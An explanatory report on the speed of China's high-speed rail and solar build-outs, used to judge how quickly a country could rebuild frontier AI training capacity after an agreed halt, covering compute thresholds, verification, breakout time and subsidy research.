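# How fast China built solar factories, high-speed rail and pandemic supplies, and what this implies for rebuilding AI training capacity

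## What a restart of frontier AI training would have to rebuild

China has carried out some of the fastest industrial expansions on record. It has opened more than 50,000 km of high-speed railway, multiplied its output of solar panels, and in early 2020 raised mask production several-fold within weeks. In debates over international limits on AI, some people cite these cases as evidence that if an agreement halted the training of the most advanced models and then broke down, China could rebuild the means to train them just as fast. The claim matters because a government is unlikely to accept a halt that its rival could undo before anyone had time to respond.

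No agreement to halt or cap frontier AI training exists. In September 2026 Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed to open a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Plans for their November meeting in Shenzhen covered shared testing methods and a direct alert line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Researchers have outlined a much more ambitious agreement in "Plan A" of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that plan, the two countries pause frontier development in 2035, once AI matches top human experts, and start again in 2040, as Gan (2026) recounts in *Agreements Have a Clock*. A restart, meaning the resumption or rebuilding of frontier training after an agreed halt or cap, can therefore either be scheduled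 in the agreement or breach it.

### What a frontier training run needs

An AI model of the current kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training run adjusts step by step until the model performs well on its training data. The work is arithmetic on an enormous scale. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), and "compute" means both this amount of calculation and the hardware that performs it. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, separate the total FLOP of a training run, a rough proxy for what the finished model can do, from FLOP per second, the speed of the hardware. Together they give the length of a run:

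training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 50% utilisation (half their theoretical speed) need 7.3 days for 10²² FLOP and two years for 10²⁴, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) calculate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. By the same formula, 16,000 chips would finish the larger run in about 18 hours if utilisation stayed at 50%.

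That proviso is demanding because a processor can't calculate while it waits for data. AI chips therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory placed beside the processor to supply data quickly. Al Ramiah and colleagues point to the ratio of calculations to memory operations as a guide to whether processing speed or memory limits a system. The chips in a large cluster must also exchange intermediate results throughout the run, so the links between them matter almost as much as the chips.

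Few companies can make these parts. Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Two or three companies dominate HBM, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. China's own emerging supply chain already produces some notable AI chips.

The cluster then needs a building with enough power and cooling. The largest new sites are designed for about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that data centres also contain many specialised components besides the chips, and that suppliers' records of these parts can reveal a hidden site. Any of these parts could also delay a government trying to rebuild quickly.

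Software and data take up almost no space and would survive a halt more easily than hardware, but a skilled workforce is harder to preserve. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers worldwide, of whom probably only some hundreds are critical to frontier development. They reach the larger figure by adding up the contributors named for six models and allowing for companies that publish no such lists. The counts range from 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5 down to 199, 177 and 168 for the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2. The main AI hardware companies employ about a million people, though perhaps only a few thousand of them are crucial researchers. Without such specialists, a country would find it very difficult to set up state-of-the-art chip production domestically, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About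 AI Development* (2025).

Frontier AI training capacity consists of the chips, data centres, electricity, software and staff needed to train a model as capable as the best in existence.

### What a halt or cap would restrict

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California is detailed enough to show the conditions from which a restart would begin. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. The core of the draft is a set of numerical limits, which Scher and colleagues call best guesses.

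| Limit | Size | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10²² FLOP | Larger training runs need approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ FLOP | Ban on larger runs that train an existing model further |
| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on all larger training runs |
| Covered chip cluster | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Chips must sit in a declared and monitored facility |

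An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100 chip. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The Strict Threshold is slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, and a frontier training run today uses far more.

Limits on FLOP would be hard to enforce unless inspectors knew where the chips were. Each country would have 120 days to find every covered cluster, move it into a declared facility and hand over a register listing the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

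The chips could go on running existing models for customers. Inspectors would use cameras, power meters and repeat runs of declared workloads to check that nobody was training a large new model on them. Connecting the chips with slow cables would be a simple safeguard, since training sends much more data between chips than ordinary use does. If the technical body could not establish what a cluster was being used for, the operator would have to switch it off, and inspectors would verify that it stayed off.

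The draft also covers chip factories. Monitoring would begin with the fabrication of processors and high-bandwidth memory, and a plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Sales of chipmaking equipment, even between members, would need the consent of both the United States and China. The two countries could also cap the world's annual output of AI chips, with the stated aim of preventing any country from building up enough production for a "rapid breakout".

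The restrictions also cover research, including work on better chips, better ways of making them and more efficient training methods. Scher and colleagues justify the ban on research into training methods with a historical estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. After three more years at that pace, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match an earlier run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If this research continued despite the ban, a country restarting training would need fewer chips than before the halt to reach the same capability.

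### Breakout time, open and secret

Breakout time is the time from a decision to restart until the country reaches a prohibited level of AI capability. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where the 2015 deal with Iran was meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for one bomb. Scher and colleagues apply it to the time a group would need to create superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Breakout time depends heavily on the endpoint chosen. A big cluster could exceed the draft's 10²⁴ limit within a day and still produce only a model no better than those already in use.

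In an open restart, a government announces that it is leaving the agreement. The draft would require 12 months' notice, during which the country would have to give up or permanently disable its covered clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. If it then moved towards superintelligence, the remaining members could use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes on its hardware.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes a much shorter notice period of four months for a cap on training compute. The figure assumes that a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to complete, and the fastest planned gigawatt site is due to take 12 months, so members would need to be free of the cap about as quickly.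 Finke also considers a fixed end date a weakness, because developers who expect no renewal can spend the last part of the term preparing. Much of an open restart could therefore happen before it is announced, so breakout time has to be measured from the decision to restart.

A restart avoids the political reaction while it stays secret, but the need to hide it limits its size. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably detect one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think detection may become quite difficult below 100. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company but had matched only 15% of the total to identified facilities. Governments have other leads, including payments,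 suppliers' files, informants and the movements of known specialists. Under the draft, they could also request surprise inspections, up to 20 a year in any one country, but each would need consensus in a council that includes China, so China could block an inspection on its own soil.

The other side needs to know how much time it would have left after discovering the project. Gan calls this the response window and models how it changes during a pause. Capabilities stand still but the stock of chips keeps growing, so a country that starts cheating later has more hardware. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months, and a country six months behind the leader would need 12 months to catch up if it broke the pause at once. Two years into the pause, it would need only 5.74 months. The inputs are illustrative assumptions, several of them from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and not estimates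 of China's actual position. The mechanism applies to any pause that lets chips accumulate, and the draft's cap on annual production is meant to slow it.

### Three starting points

How much a country would have to rebuild depends on what the halt has left standing.

In starting point A, the chips are intact but idle or under seal. The country has to regain control of them, restore fast links and full power, and reassemble its research teams. The draft leads here by default because it allows chips to exist. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that this may make breakout time too short, but accept the risk because they expect monitoring and enforcement to hold. They mention two stronger locks but leave them out of their text: switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, and chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing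 a licence. With such locks, intact chips might be of little use to a country that withdrew. A long halt without replacements would also wear down the stock, because AI chips typically last only a few years.

In starting point B, the chips are gone but the factories that make them still run. The wait then depends on how many chips a frontier run requires and how many working chips the factories can deliver each month. These factories include the plants that make HBM and the plants that package it with the processor, because a shortage at any stage delays the finished product.

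In starting point C, both the chips and the advanced production lines are gone. A country that left the draft agreement and fully honoured its exit terms would be at C, while one that gave notice but kept its hardware would still be at A. Scher and colleagues suggest that rebuilding might take "a decade or more" if the existing chips and the chip supply chain had been decommissioned. That figure is a judgement, and it fits a case where no foreign supplier is left to sell chips or machines. A country that had lost its own lines while others kept theirs could try to buy or smuggle what it lacked.

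### The government's tools

Railways, solar factories and mask lines all grew through state-directed build-outs, rapid expansions in which the government used some mix of five tools. Long-term plans, which the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, helps draw up, set targets years ahead so that companies, banks and local officials know which industries will get support. Orders to state-owned firms can start construction or production before there is any prospect of profit. Subsidies, such as grants or tax breaks, lower the cost of building and running a plant. Cheap credit and land come from state-owned banks and from local governments, which control the supply of building plots and can offer them to favoured investors below the market price. A purchase guarantee, a promise to buy whatever producers cannot sell, removes the risk that a factory built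 for an emergency will stand empty afterwards.

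## High-speed rail: a fixed plan, purchased technology and repeated designs

China used most of these tools to build its high-speed railways. A long-term plan fixed the routes, state-owned firms laid the track, and state banks and provincial governments supplied loans and land. *China's High-Speed Rail Development* (Lawrence, Bullock and Liu, 2019) describes the programme for the World Bank, which had helped finance about 2,600 km of the lines. It draws partly on a report by a Chinese railway design company, so it largely reflects an insider's view, though it is blunt about the finances.

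China's high-speed rail network is an attractive precedent because it grew rapidly after 2008, but the years of preparation before then matter just as much for AI. A country that had lost both its chips and its chip factories would also need time to prepare before its AI training capacity could grow rapidly.

### Preparation, from the 1990s to 2008

Serious planning began in the 1990s under the Ministry of Railways, which both ran and regulated almost all of China's public railways, according to *Chinese High Speed Rail Leapfrog Development* (Barrett, 2014). At first the ministry concentrated on a series of campaigns to raise speeds on existing track. The sixth, completed in April 2007, upgraded about 6,000 km and introduced trains capable of 250 km/h. Most of these trains still shared busy lines with freight, and their average speeds stayed moderate.

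A 30 km trial line in Shanghai used magnets to lift and drive its trains. It worked, but it was very expensive and could not connect with the existing network, so China chose conventional track. Two sections of high-speed line, over 500 km in total, opened in 2003 and 2006 for testing, while a special group adapted foreign power and signalling systems for Chinese use.

In 2004 the State Council, China's cabinet, approved the Medium- and Long-Term Railway Plan, which called for 12,000 km of high-speed line by 2020 in four north–south and four east–west corridors. The plan was meant to relieve congestion. Freight was growing by about 7.5% a year, and most main lines were full or nearly full. Moving long-distance passengers to new tracks would free the old ones for freight.

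The first new-generation line, between Beijing and Tianjin, opened in August 2008 with a top speed of 350 km/h. This was more than a decade after planning began, five years after the first test section and four years after the 2004 plan.

### Rapid opening after 2008

The global financial crisis led China to enlarge the programme. The central government wanted construction to support the economy, and the provinces were keen to invest. A revised plan in 2008 raised the 2020 target to 16,000 km. The first long-distance route, between Wuhan and Guangzhou, opened in 2009. By December 2012, high-speed lines ran from Beijing to Guangzhou (2,105 km) and to Shanghai (1,318 km). The State Council had decided in 2003 to build the Shanghai line. A further revision in 2016 doubled the number of corridors and set a target of 30,000 km by 2020.

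The network passed that target comfortably. Xinhua's *China's railway mileage tops 165,000 km* (2026) puts it at 37,900 km at the start of 2021 and 50,400 km at the end of 2025, with about 60,000 km planned for 2030. Dividing each increase by the number of years gives the average pace:

| Period | High-speed network at the end | Average added per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2017 | 25,162 km | about 2,500 km |
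| 2018–2020 | 37,900 km | about 4,200 km |
| 2021–2025 | 50,400 km | 2,500 km |
| 2026–2030 (plan) | about 60,000 km | about 1,900 km |

The fastest growth therefore came a decade or more after the first test line. The pace has since eased. China opened 2,862 km of high-speed line in 2025, while the operator aimed to open a little over 2,000 km of new railway of every kind in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China State Railway Grows First-Half Earnings on Robust Demand, Lower Debt Ratio*. It had opened 1,625 km by the end of September, according to 郑 (2026), *今年前三季度全国铁路完成固定资产投资6012亿元*. The high-speed network is projected to reach 70,000 km by 2035, according to Xinhua's *China railway passenger trips hit record high in first three quarters* (2026).

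Lawrence and colleagues write that nobody can modify a railway plan once the government has released it, and they count this stability among the main causes of the programme's speed. The targets did change twice in twelve years, but they rose both times. A contractor that bought expensive machinery in 2005 could be confident of having work for it in 2015.

The World Bank's figure of 25,162 km includes every new line with a design speed of 200 km/h or more, even some that also carry freight. The International Union of Railways sets the threshold for new high-speed track at 250 km/h, according to *Heading Off Track*, a critical study of Chinese rail policy by ITIF, an American think tank. At the end of 2017, trains ran at 300 to 350 km/h on only about 10,000 km of the network and at 200 to 250 km/h on the other 15,000 km. The early targets also listed the regional networks around big cities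 separately from the main corridors, so the actual total overstates how far China exceeded them. Even so, China built a very large amount of the fastest class of railway, about 10,000 km in under ten years.

### The 2004 tender

When the State Council decided to build the Beijing–Shanghai line, Chinese manufacturers could not make the trains. Zhang Shuguang of the Ministry of Railways estimated that catching up through domestic research might take more than ten years. Liu Zhijun, who became minister in 2003 and wanted to build quickly, chose to buy the technology.

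On 17 June 2004 the ministry invited bids for trains able to run at 200 km/h. Barrett lists the terms, citing Chinese official and press sources. Bidders had to offer a competitive price, put a Chinese trademark on the finished trains and transfer key technology to a Chinese manufacturer. They had to sign the transfer agreement with that manufacturer before bidding. The manufacturer had to become able to build the trains alone, and the State Council required foreign firms to pass on later improvements.

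These terms were hard, but the ministry was the only buyer in what would soon be the world's largest high-speed rail market, and it could make several sellers compete. This strategy works only if sellers are free to accept the terms, which is no longer true for the most advanced chip technology.

The German firm Siemens asked the ministry for 350 million yuan ($56 million) per train and a further €390 million for the technology, left as many as 50 items of the tender unanswered, and lost the bid. In Japan, Hitachi and Nippon Sharyo refused to sell their train technology. Kawasaki Heavy Industries agreed to sell, over the objections of other Japanese companies, and in October 2004 won an order for 60 trains worth 9.3 billion yuan. That is 155 million yuan per train, less than half of what Siemens had asked, although the two designs differed.

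Siemens came back in 2005, when the ministry was buying faster trains, with lower prices and a full transfer of technology. By the end of that year China had four foreign designs:

| Supplier | Trains ordered | Original design | Chinese partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombardier (Canada) | 40 | Regina | Sifang, in Qingdao |
| Alstom (France) | 60 | New Pendolino | Changchun Railway Vehicles |
| Kawasaki (Japan) | 60 | E2 Shinkansen | Sifang, in Qingdao |
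| Siemens (Germany) | 60 | ICE3 | Tangshan Railway Vehicle |

Under Kawasaki's contract, production moved to China in stages. The first three trains arrived complete from Japan, Chinese workers assembled another six, and Sifang then manufactured the remaining 51 with the transferred technology. Sifang's parent company, China Southern Railway (CSR), ended the cooperation in 2008, two years into the partnership, and then built new versions of the train without Kawasaki.

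*International Technology Transfer and Domestic Innovation* (Lin, Qin and Xie, 2016) describes what such contracts usually contained, based on ministry reports and interviews with engineers. The foreign firm worked with its partner to adapt its design to Chinese conditions, supplied the blueprints, gave instructions for each manufacturing step and trained the engineers. It withheld the design principles and the data behind them, so Chinese engineers learned "the how but not the why". To develop a new variant, they had to reverse-engineer the train they were already building.

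The ministry's former chief engineer said in 2007 that China had mastered the core technologies after three years. In 2010, however, Alstom's regional head attributed about 90% of the high-speed technology then in use in China to foreign partnerships or foreign equipment. Kawasaki accused China of patent theft and maintained that its contract did not allow exports of the technology, while the ministry replied that Chinese engineers had changed the trains enough to make them Chinese. ITIF calls the arrangement a forced transfer that broke World Trade Organization rules. Whoever owns the technology, factories that could not make a high-speed train in 2003 were producing them in quantity within about five years, with foreign teachers.

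### What the transfer did for Chinese innovation

Lin and colleagues tried to measure whether the purchase also made Chinese firms more inventive. Patenting was growing quickly all over China, so comparing patent counts before and after 2004 would prove little. They used triple differences, a method that removes the growth that would probably have happened anyway.

They first identified 25 cities where CSR or its sister company, China Northern Railway (CNR), had subsidiaries, since these two groups received the foreign technology. They then used railway yearbooks to work out which classes of patent the transferred technology fell into. For each group of cities they compared growth in those classes with growth in all other classes:

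effect = (growth in railway classes − growth in other classes) in the recipient cities − (the same difference) in other cities

The first subtraction removes any general rise in Qingdao's inventiveness, since that would also increase its patents in other fields. The second removes any growth in railway technology that was happening everywhere.

Patent applications in the transferred classes rose by 42% in the recipient cities relative to this comparison. Many were modest, with applications for utility models (a Chinese category for practical changes to a product's shape or structure) rising by 38% and those for full inventions by 27%. When Lin and colleagues excluded CSR, CNR and the ministry's certified suppliers, the overall effect fell to 20%, so firms with no direct part in the railway programme had also started to patent more in these fields.

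Cities with train factories are larger and more inventive than others, which could bias the comparison. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with comparison cities of similar population, economic output, patenting and research spending, and the results barely changed. They also ran it 100 times on randomly chosen patent classes, and only three runs produced a significant positive effect.

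The effect of the contracts is hard to separate from that of the government's other support for railways. In 2008 the science ministry joined the railway ministry in a programme to develop 350 km/h trains, put nearly 10 billion yuan into it and brought in 25 universities, 11 research institutes and 51 laboratories and engineering centres. This research money probably contributed as much to some of the later patents as the foreign blueprints did. A patent count also can't show whether Chinese engineers had learned to design a train from first principles.

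The knowledge spread mainly to fields that were technically close to the transferred technology. Among firms outside CSR and CNR, patents grew much more in cities whose universities already had a strong record in related research. The 2016 paper found no benefit from being near a recipient city. The published version, *Does foreign technology transfer spur domestic innovation?* (Lin, Qin and Xie, 2021), stresses gains in patents, productivity and revenue among firms close to the recipients. Both findings can hold if the benefit seldom reached beyond the recipient city. In both versions, firms gained most when they already knew enough to use the transferred technology.

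### Building the same line many times

Most of the money went into track, bridges, tunnels and stations rather than trains. China saved time on this construction by repeating nearly the same designs.

Each speed class had standard technical specifications, including track spacing, the tightest permitted curve and embankment width. In 2007 the ministry also standardized management, with written procedures for procurement, staffing, site layout and safety on every high-speed project in the country. Design teams could reuse earlier work, and crews that had finished one line already knew the rules for the next.

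Bridges show the benefit most clearly. Many Chinese lines run on long viaducts made of many similar concrete beams resting on piers. Contractors cast the beams in mobile plants and set them in place with specialised machines. When a line was finished, the plant, machines and specialist teams moved directly to another project. This spread the cost of the equipment over several lines, which made sense only because the long-term plan included more of them.

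Each line had its own company, normally a joint venture between the national railway and the provinces along the route. The partners typically put up half the money and borrowed the rest. A province often contributed land as its share, which gave local officials a stake in clearing the route. The joint venture hired the designers, builders and supervisors. Its managers usually stayed until the line was complete, so they could not blame delays on a predecessor. The contractors' project managers could earn large bonuses. At one construction company, these ranged from zero to 150% of basic salary, depending on safety, quality, punctual completion and financial management.

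Construction usually began less than a year after the feasibility study started. That period excludes the time taken to choose the line, which the national plan had already done before the study began, and the earlier round of studies required until 2015. Once built, a line had to pass several rounds of inspection and test runs before opening, and formal acceptance normally came after a year of trial operation.

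Lawrence and colleagues compared the cost of 60 projects in 2017 prices:

| Design speed | Average cost per km |
|---|---|
| 350 km/h | 139 million yuan ($20.6 million) |
| 250 km/h | 114 million yuan ($16.9 million) |
| 200 km/h | 104 million yuan ($15.4 million) |

Lawrence and colleagues put these costs at least 40% below Europe's, using a European Court of Auditors sample of ten lines. Costs varied widely, and one project could cost twice as much as another with the same design speed, depending on terrain and land prices. The figure for 200 km/h is based on only six lines. Chinese wages were also lower, but Lawrence and colleagues do not calculate how much of the gap this explains. They consider standard designs and procedures a key factor, and the steady flow of orders another.

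### The Wenzhou collision

On 23 July 2011 one high-speed train ran into another near Wenzhou, in eastern China, killing 40 people and injuring 172. The government published its inquiry on 28 December, about three months later than expected. It blamed serious design flaws in the signalling and train control equipment, poor management and the mishandling of a lightning strike, according to Railway Gazette.

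According to the inquiry, a fuse failed in a signal assembly during a storm with up to 50 lightning strikes a minute. The equipment should then have stopped all traffic, but one signal stayed green, and the circuit that detects trains on that stretch of track apparently stopped working. The faulty signalling stopped train D3115 there. Its driver could not reach the dispatcher by radio, and the control centre's display showed the line as clear, so the dispatcher let train D301 proceed. After more than seven minutes, D3115 moved again and reappeared on the display. The dispatchers saw the danger and tried to call D301's driver, but the trains collided less than a minute later.

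The State Council heard that 54 people shared the blame, including Liu Zhijun, the minister behind the 2004 purchase, whom the government had dismissed over corruption charges. The inquiry discussed whether rapid construction had contributed to the faults, but did not disclose whether other lines had similar faults.

*Has the Wenzhou Train Crash Derailed China's High-Speed Railway Plan?* (Yang and Cao, 2012) reports that the government admitted it had expanded the network too quickly. It lowered train speeds, ordered more safety checks and reviewed its construction plans. Construction slowed as credit tightened and the crash increased doubts about whether the ministry could pay its debts. Yang and Cao still expected the programme to survive, and it did. The full line from Beijing to Guangzhou was in service 17 months after the collision. In 2013 the government split the ministry into a regulator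 and a state-owned company, now called China State Railway Group, which took over the trains, most of the network and the debt.

### Lines that cannot pay for themselves

Many of the lines opened during the rapid phase earn too little to repay their loans. Lawrence and colleagues tested 31 of them using 2016 traffic, assuming that debt covered half the construction cost and was repaid over 20 years at 5% interest.

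| | 200–250 km/h lines | 300–350 km/h lines |
|---|---|---|
| Lines tested | 16 | 15 |
| Could cover running costs and maintenance | 5 | 15 |
| Could also pay interest | 0 | 9 |
| Could also repay the loan | 0 | 5 |

Low fares were the main cause. The slower lines earned 0.28 yuan for each kilometre a passenger travelled, compared with 0.50 yuan on the faster ones, and fares had hardly changed since 2007. At those prices a typical slower line needed about 21 million passengers a year along its whole length to cover maintenance, and 85 million to service its debt in full. No European high-speed line carried more than 20 million. In 2016 the government gave the operator more freedom to set fares, and a coastal line soon raised its average fare by over 23%.

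A railway can be worth building even if ticket sales never repay the loans. Lawrence and colleagues estimated that the network open in 2015 would return 8% a year to society, counting benefits such as shorter journeys and fewer road accidents. They put the purely financial return at about 6%, roughly the operator's borrowing rate. Both figures are forecasts over 30 years of operation and assume that traffic keeps growing. They cover only the lines open by 2015, and China has since extended the network into less populous regions.

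The operator's total debt was 6.2 trillion yuan (about $855 billion) at the end of 2024, according to Chinascope's *China's Railway Investment Reaches Record High Despite Mounting Debt Concerns*, which cites press reports in Hong Kong and Taiwan. This figure covers the whole company, including its conventional railways. According to the same reports, only a handful of high-speed routes, about 5% of the network, are profitable, and at least 26 stations are idle.

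The company's ratio of debt to assets fell from 63.52% at the end of 2024 to 61.49% at the end of September 2026, according to Xinhua's *前三季度国铁集团实现营业总收入9143亿元* (2026). The debt itself may not have shrunk, because the company's assets grow with every new line. Its net profit for the first nine months of 2026 was 13 billion yuan, about 0.2% of its debt at the end of 2024.

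## Solar manufacturing: city subsidies, foreign demand and excess capacity

In the early years of China's solar industry, city governments backed private companies, which bought their machines abroad and sold nearly everything they made to foreign customers. The central government, which planned the railway network and was its main customer, played neither role in solar then. It stepped in when the foreign customers disappeared, and is now trying to shrink the industry, with little success so far.

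Solar panels resemble AI chips more than railways do, because panels and chips are both made from purified silicon in specialised factories. But a solar cell is far simpler than a processor, and China never had trouble buying the machines to make solar cells.

### Machines, founders and customers from abroad

Making a solar panel takes four main steps. Chemical plants refine silicon into a very pure form called polysilicon. Wafer factories melt the polysilicon into blocks and slice them into thin wafers. Cell factories treat the wafers to make cells, which turn light into electricity, and module factories wire the cells together and seal them behind glass. The industry measures polysilicon in tonnes and the other products by the power they can deliver in full sunlight, in gigawatts (GW).

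The early Chinese companies equipped their factories with American and European machines. The critical technology was built into these machines, as Nahm (2023) explains in *How Solar Developed from the Bottom-Up in China*, so a company could make good cells without developing the core processes itself. The German manufacturer Centrotherm was selling production lines to Chinese firms as early as 2000. Most of the founders were Chinese scientists who had trained in foreign solar laboratories, above all at the University of New South Wales in Australia, and then returned to their home towns. By 2007 Chinese companies were mass-producing modules with cells at least as efficient as their competitors', although Chinese laboratories still lagged.

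Most customers were in Europe, where governments subsidised solar electricity generously. China had no national subsidy of this kind before 2009. Its manufacturers exported more than 90% of what they made, and less than 2% of production went into Chinese installations.

### Export growth with help from the cities

Between 2004 and 2013 the output of Chinese solar firms grew by 76% a year, according to Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Ray of Hope?*, the most detailed study of the industry's subsidies. The doubling time, the period in which a quantity growing at a steady rate doubles, follows from the growth rate:

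doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + annual growth rate)

At 76% growth a year, output doubles about every 15 months and grows roughly 160-fold in nine years. These high percentages were easier to reach because output was tiny at the start.

The first city subsidy in the data is from 2007. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues place the fastest growth between 2006 and 2010, but the industry was already expanding before then. So foreign demand and private founders seem to have started the boom, and subsidies then added to it.

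Some local support probably began before 2007. The researchers counted published regulations, but Chinese cities can also help favoured companies through private arrangements. Two of the best-known examples are Wuxi, which supported the panel maker Suntech, and Xinyu, which supported LDK Solar. Officials had a personal reason to help local companies, because their promotion depended partly on local economic growth.

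Cities also wanted results quickly. In many places a company had to build a plant of an agreed size by an agreed date or lose its grants, tax reductions and land discount. New companies in the official high-technology zones paid no income tax for the first two years after becoming profitable. These terms rewarded mass production much more than research.

### Beijing creates a market at home

European demand weakened in the financial crisis of 2008–09, then recovered and boomed briefly. Chinese manufacturers borrowed heavily during the boom to build more plants. Demand fell again in 2011, when the eurozone crisis led governments to cut their solar subsidies.

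The central government introduced its first nationwide subsidy for solar electricity in 2009, as part of its wider economic stimulus, but domestic demand grew slowly. According to Nahm's figures, installations in China absorbed 4% of national production in 2010 and only 15% in 2013. In 2010 the government put solar on its list of strategic emerging industries, which encouraged state-owned banks to keep lending and local governments to guarantee the loans, even though the world already had too many solar factories.

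In 2012, the United States imposed anti-dumping duties, the European Union opened trade investigations, and hundreds of Chinese solar firms stopped operating, according to *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS. The crisis peaked in 2013 with the collapse of Suntech and LDK, whose home cities had backed them from early on. The Chinese government then raised its targets for domestic installation and agreed with the EU on export prices.

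This rescue matters for the AI comparison because a government can replace lost foreign buyers if it has a use for the product at home. China had an enormous need for electricity, but domestic demand still took about three years to grow noticeably, and by then many of the companies could no longer be saved.

### Consolidation and a second expansion

The companies that survived were larger and more competitive. From 2015 China's planning agency, the NDRC, lowered the payments for solar electricity step by step, and the Top Runner programme rewarded projects that used more efficient panels. China reached its 2020 installation target three years early, and the government then moved to competitive bidding for new projects.

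In 2020 Xi Jinping announced that China's carbon emissions would peak before 2030 and reach net zero before 2060. Local governments responded with a new round of cheap land, tax breaks and finance for solar factories. In 2023 China installed 217 GW of panels, about as much as the rest of the world. Its manufacturers also switched quickly to TOPCon, a more efficient cell design, which rose from 8% to 70% of the market in three years.

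By 2024 Chinese factories dominated every step of production, as industry association figures quoted by CSIS show:

| Product | China's share of world output, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Polysilicon | 93.2% |
| Wafers | 96.6% |
| Cells | 92.3% |
| Modules | 86.4% |

It had taken about two decades to get there from the first export factories.

### What the city subsidies changed

To measure how much of the growth came from subsidies, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues searched a legal database for solar regulations in 358 Chinese cities (including their surrounding towns and countryside) and read each text. They found 78 policies that offered a stated amount of money. For instance, Hefei offered a 12% subsidy on new production lines in 2018, and Guilin paid 10,000 yuan in 2011 to firms whose research centres won provincial certification. By 2020, 43 cities had adopted at least one such policy. They then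 traced 1,718 solar manufacturers and added up their patents, revenue and other results by city.

A simple comparison of cities with and without subsidies would mislead. A city might pay because its solar firms are already thriving, or because they are falling behind. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues therefore used a method called synthetic difference-in-differences. For the cities that adopted a subsidy in a given year, they built a comparison group out of cities that never adopted one, giving more weight to some than to others until the group as a whole had followed nearly the same path beforehand. In a plain-language summary of March 2026 they call these the "doppelganger" cities. The calculation is then:

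effect = (change in the subsidising cities) − (change in the weighted comparison cities)

The method assumes that both groups would have followed parallel trends without the subsidy. If a city started paying subsidies just when a local company was about to expand anyway, the estimate would include growth that the subsidy didn't cause. For the earliest adopters, the match depends on only three years of data, from 2004 to 2006.

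Solar firms in the subsidising cities filed 64% more patents than they otherwise would have. For the average city, that meant 21.5 a year instead of 13.1. Poor-quality patents do not seem to explain the rise. The rise was about as large when the researchers weighted each patent by how often later patents cited it, and they found no significant increase in design patents, the least demanding kind. Many of the new patents described better ways to manufacture, which fits the idea that firms learned by producing. The gains built up gradually and lasted at least 13 years.

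The type of subsidy made a large difference. The estimates below are on a roughly logarithmic scale, where 0.5 means an increase of about 65% and 0.69 means a doubling:

| Subsidy for | Cities by 2020 | Patents | Number of solar firms | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installing panels | 30 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Production | 19 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 1.77 |
| Production and innovation together | 10 | 1.06 | 0.41 | 2.50 |

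All the estimates except those for installation differ reliably from zero. The largest figures are less exact than they look, because many cities started with almost no solar industry. Part of the gap between the installation estimates and the others also arises because a city that pays its residents to install panels helps manufacturers wherever they are, and a comparison between cities misses most of that benefit. The comparison also doesn't measure the effect of Beijing's national installation subsidies, which helped the industry survive after 2012.

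Many other city policies offered no money and only urged firms to invest, announced goals or provided information. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues report in a footnote, without giving the estimates, that these policies had no effect on any outcome. This result applies to cities' own announcements, not to Beijing's, which reach every city at once. Xi's 2020 pledge did set off a wave of investment, but after local governments had backed it with land, tax breaks and credit. For AI, this suggests that a declared national goal is weak evidence of a coming build-out until it has financial backing.

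### From city gains to national growth

Subsidised cities might have gained only by taking business from their neighbours. To test this, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues built a mathematical model of the whole country. Firms in the model decide whether to enter the industry. They produce and innovate, sell to other cities and abroad, and learn from one another's innovations. The researchers could not observe the size of every subsidy, so they adjusted the subsidies in the model until the simulated cities gained about as much as the actual ones. The best fit was a subsidy of 16% for production, 8% for installation and 12% for innovation.

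They then ran the model again without subsidies. With the level of 2006 set to 1, the results for 2020 were:

| | Without subsidies | With subsidies | Share due to subsidies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 3.7 | 6.7 | 45% |
| Revenue | 3.7 | 6.0 | 38% |
| Price | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% |

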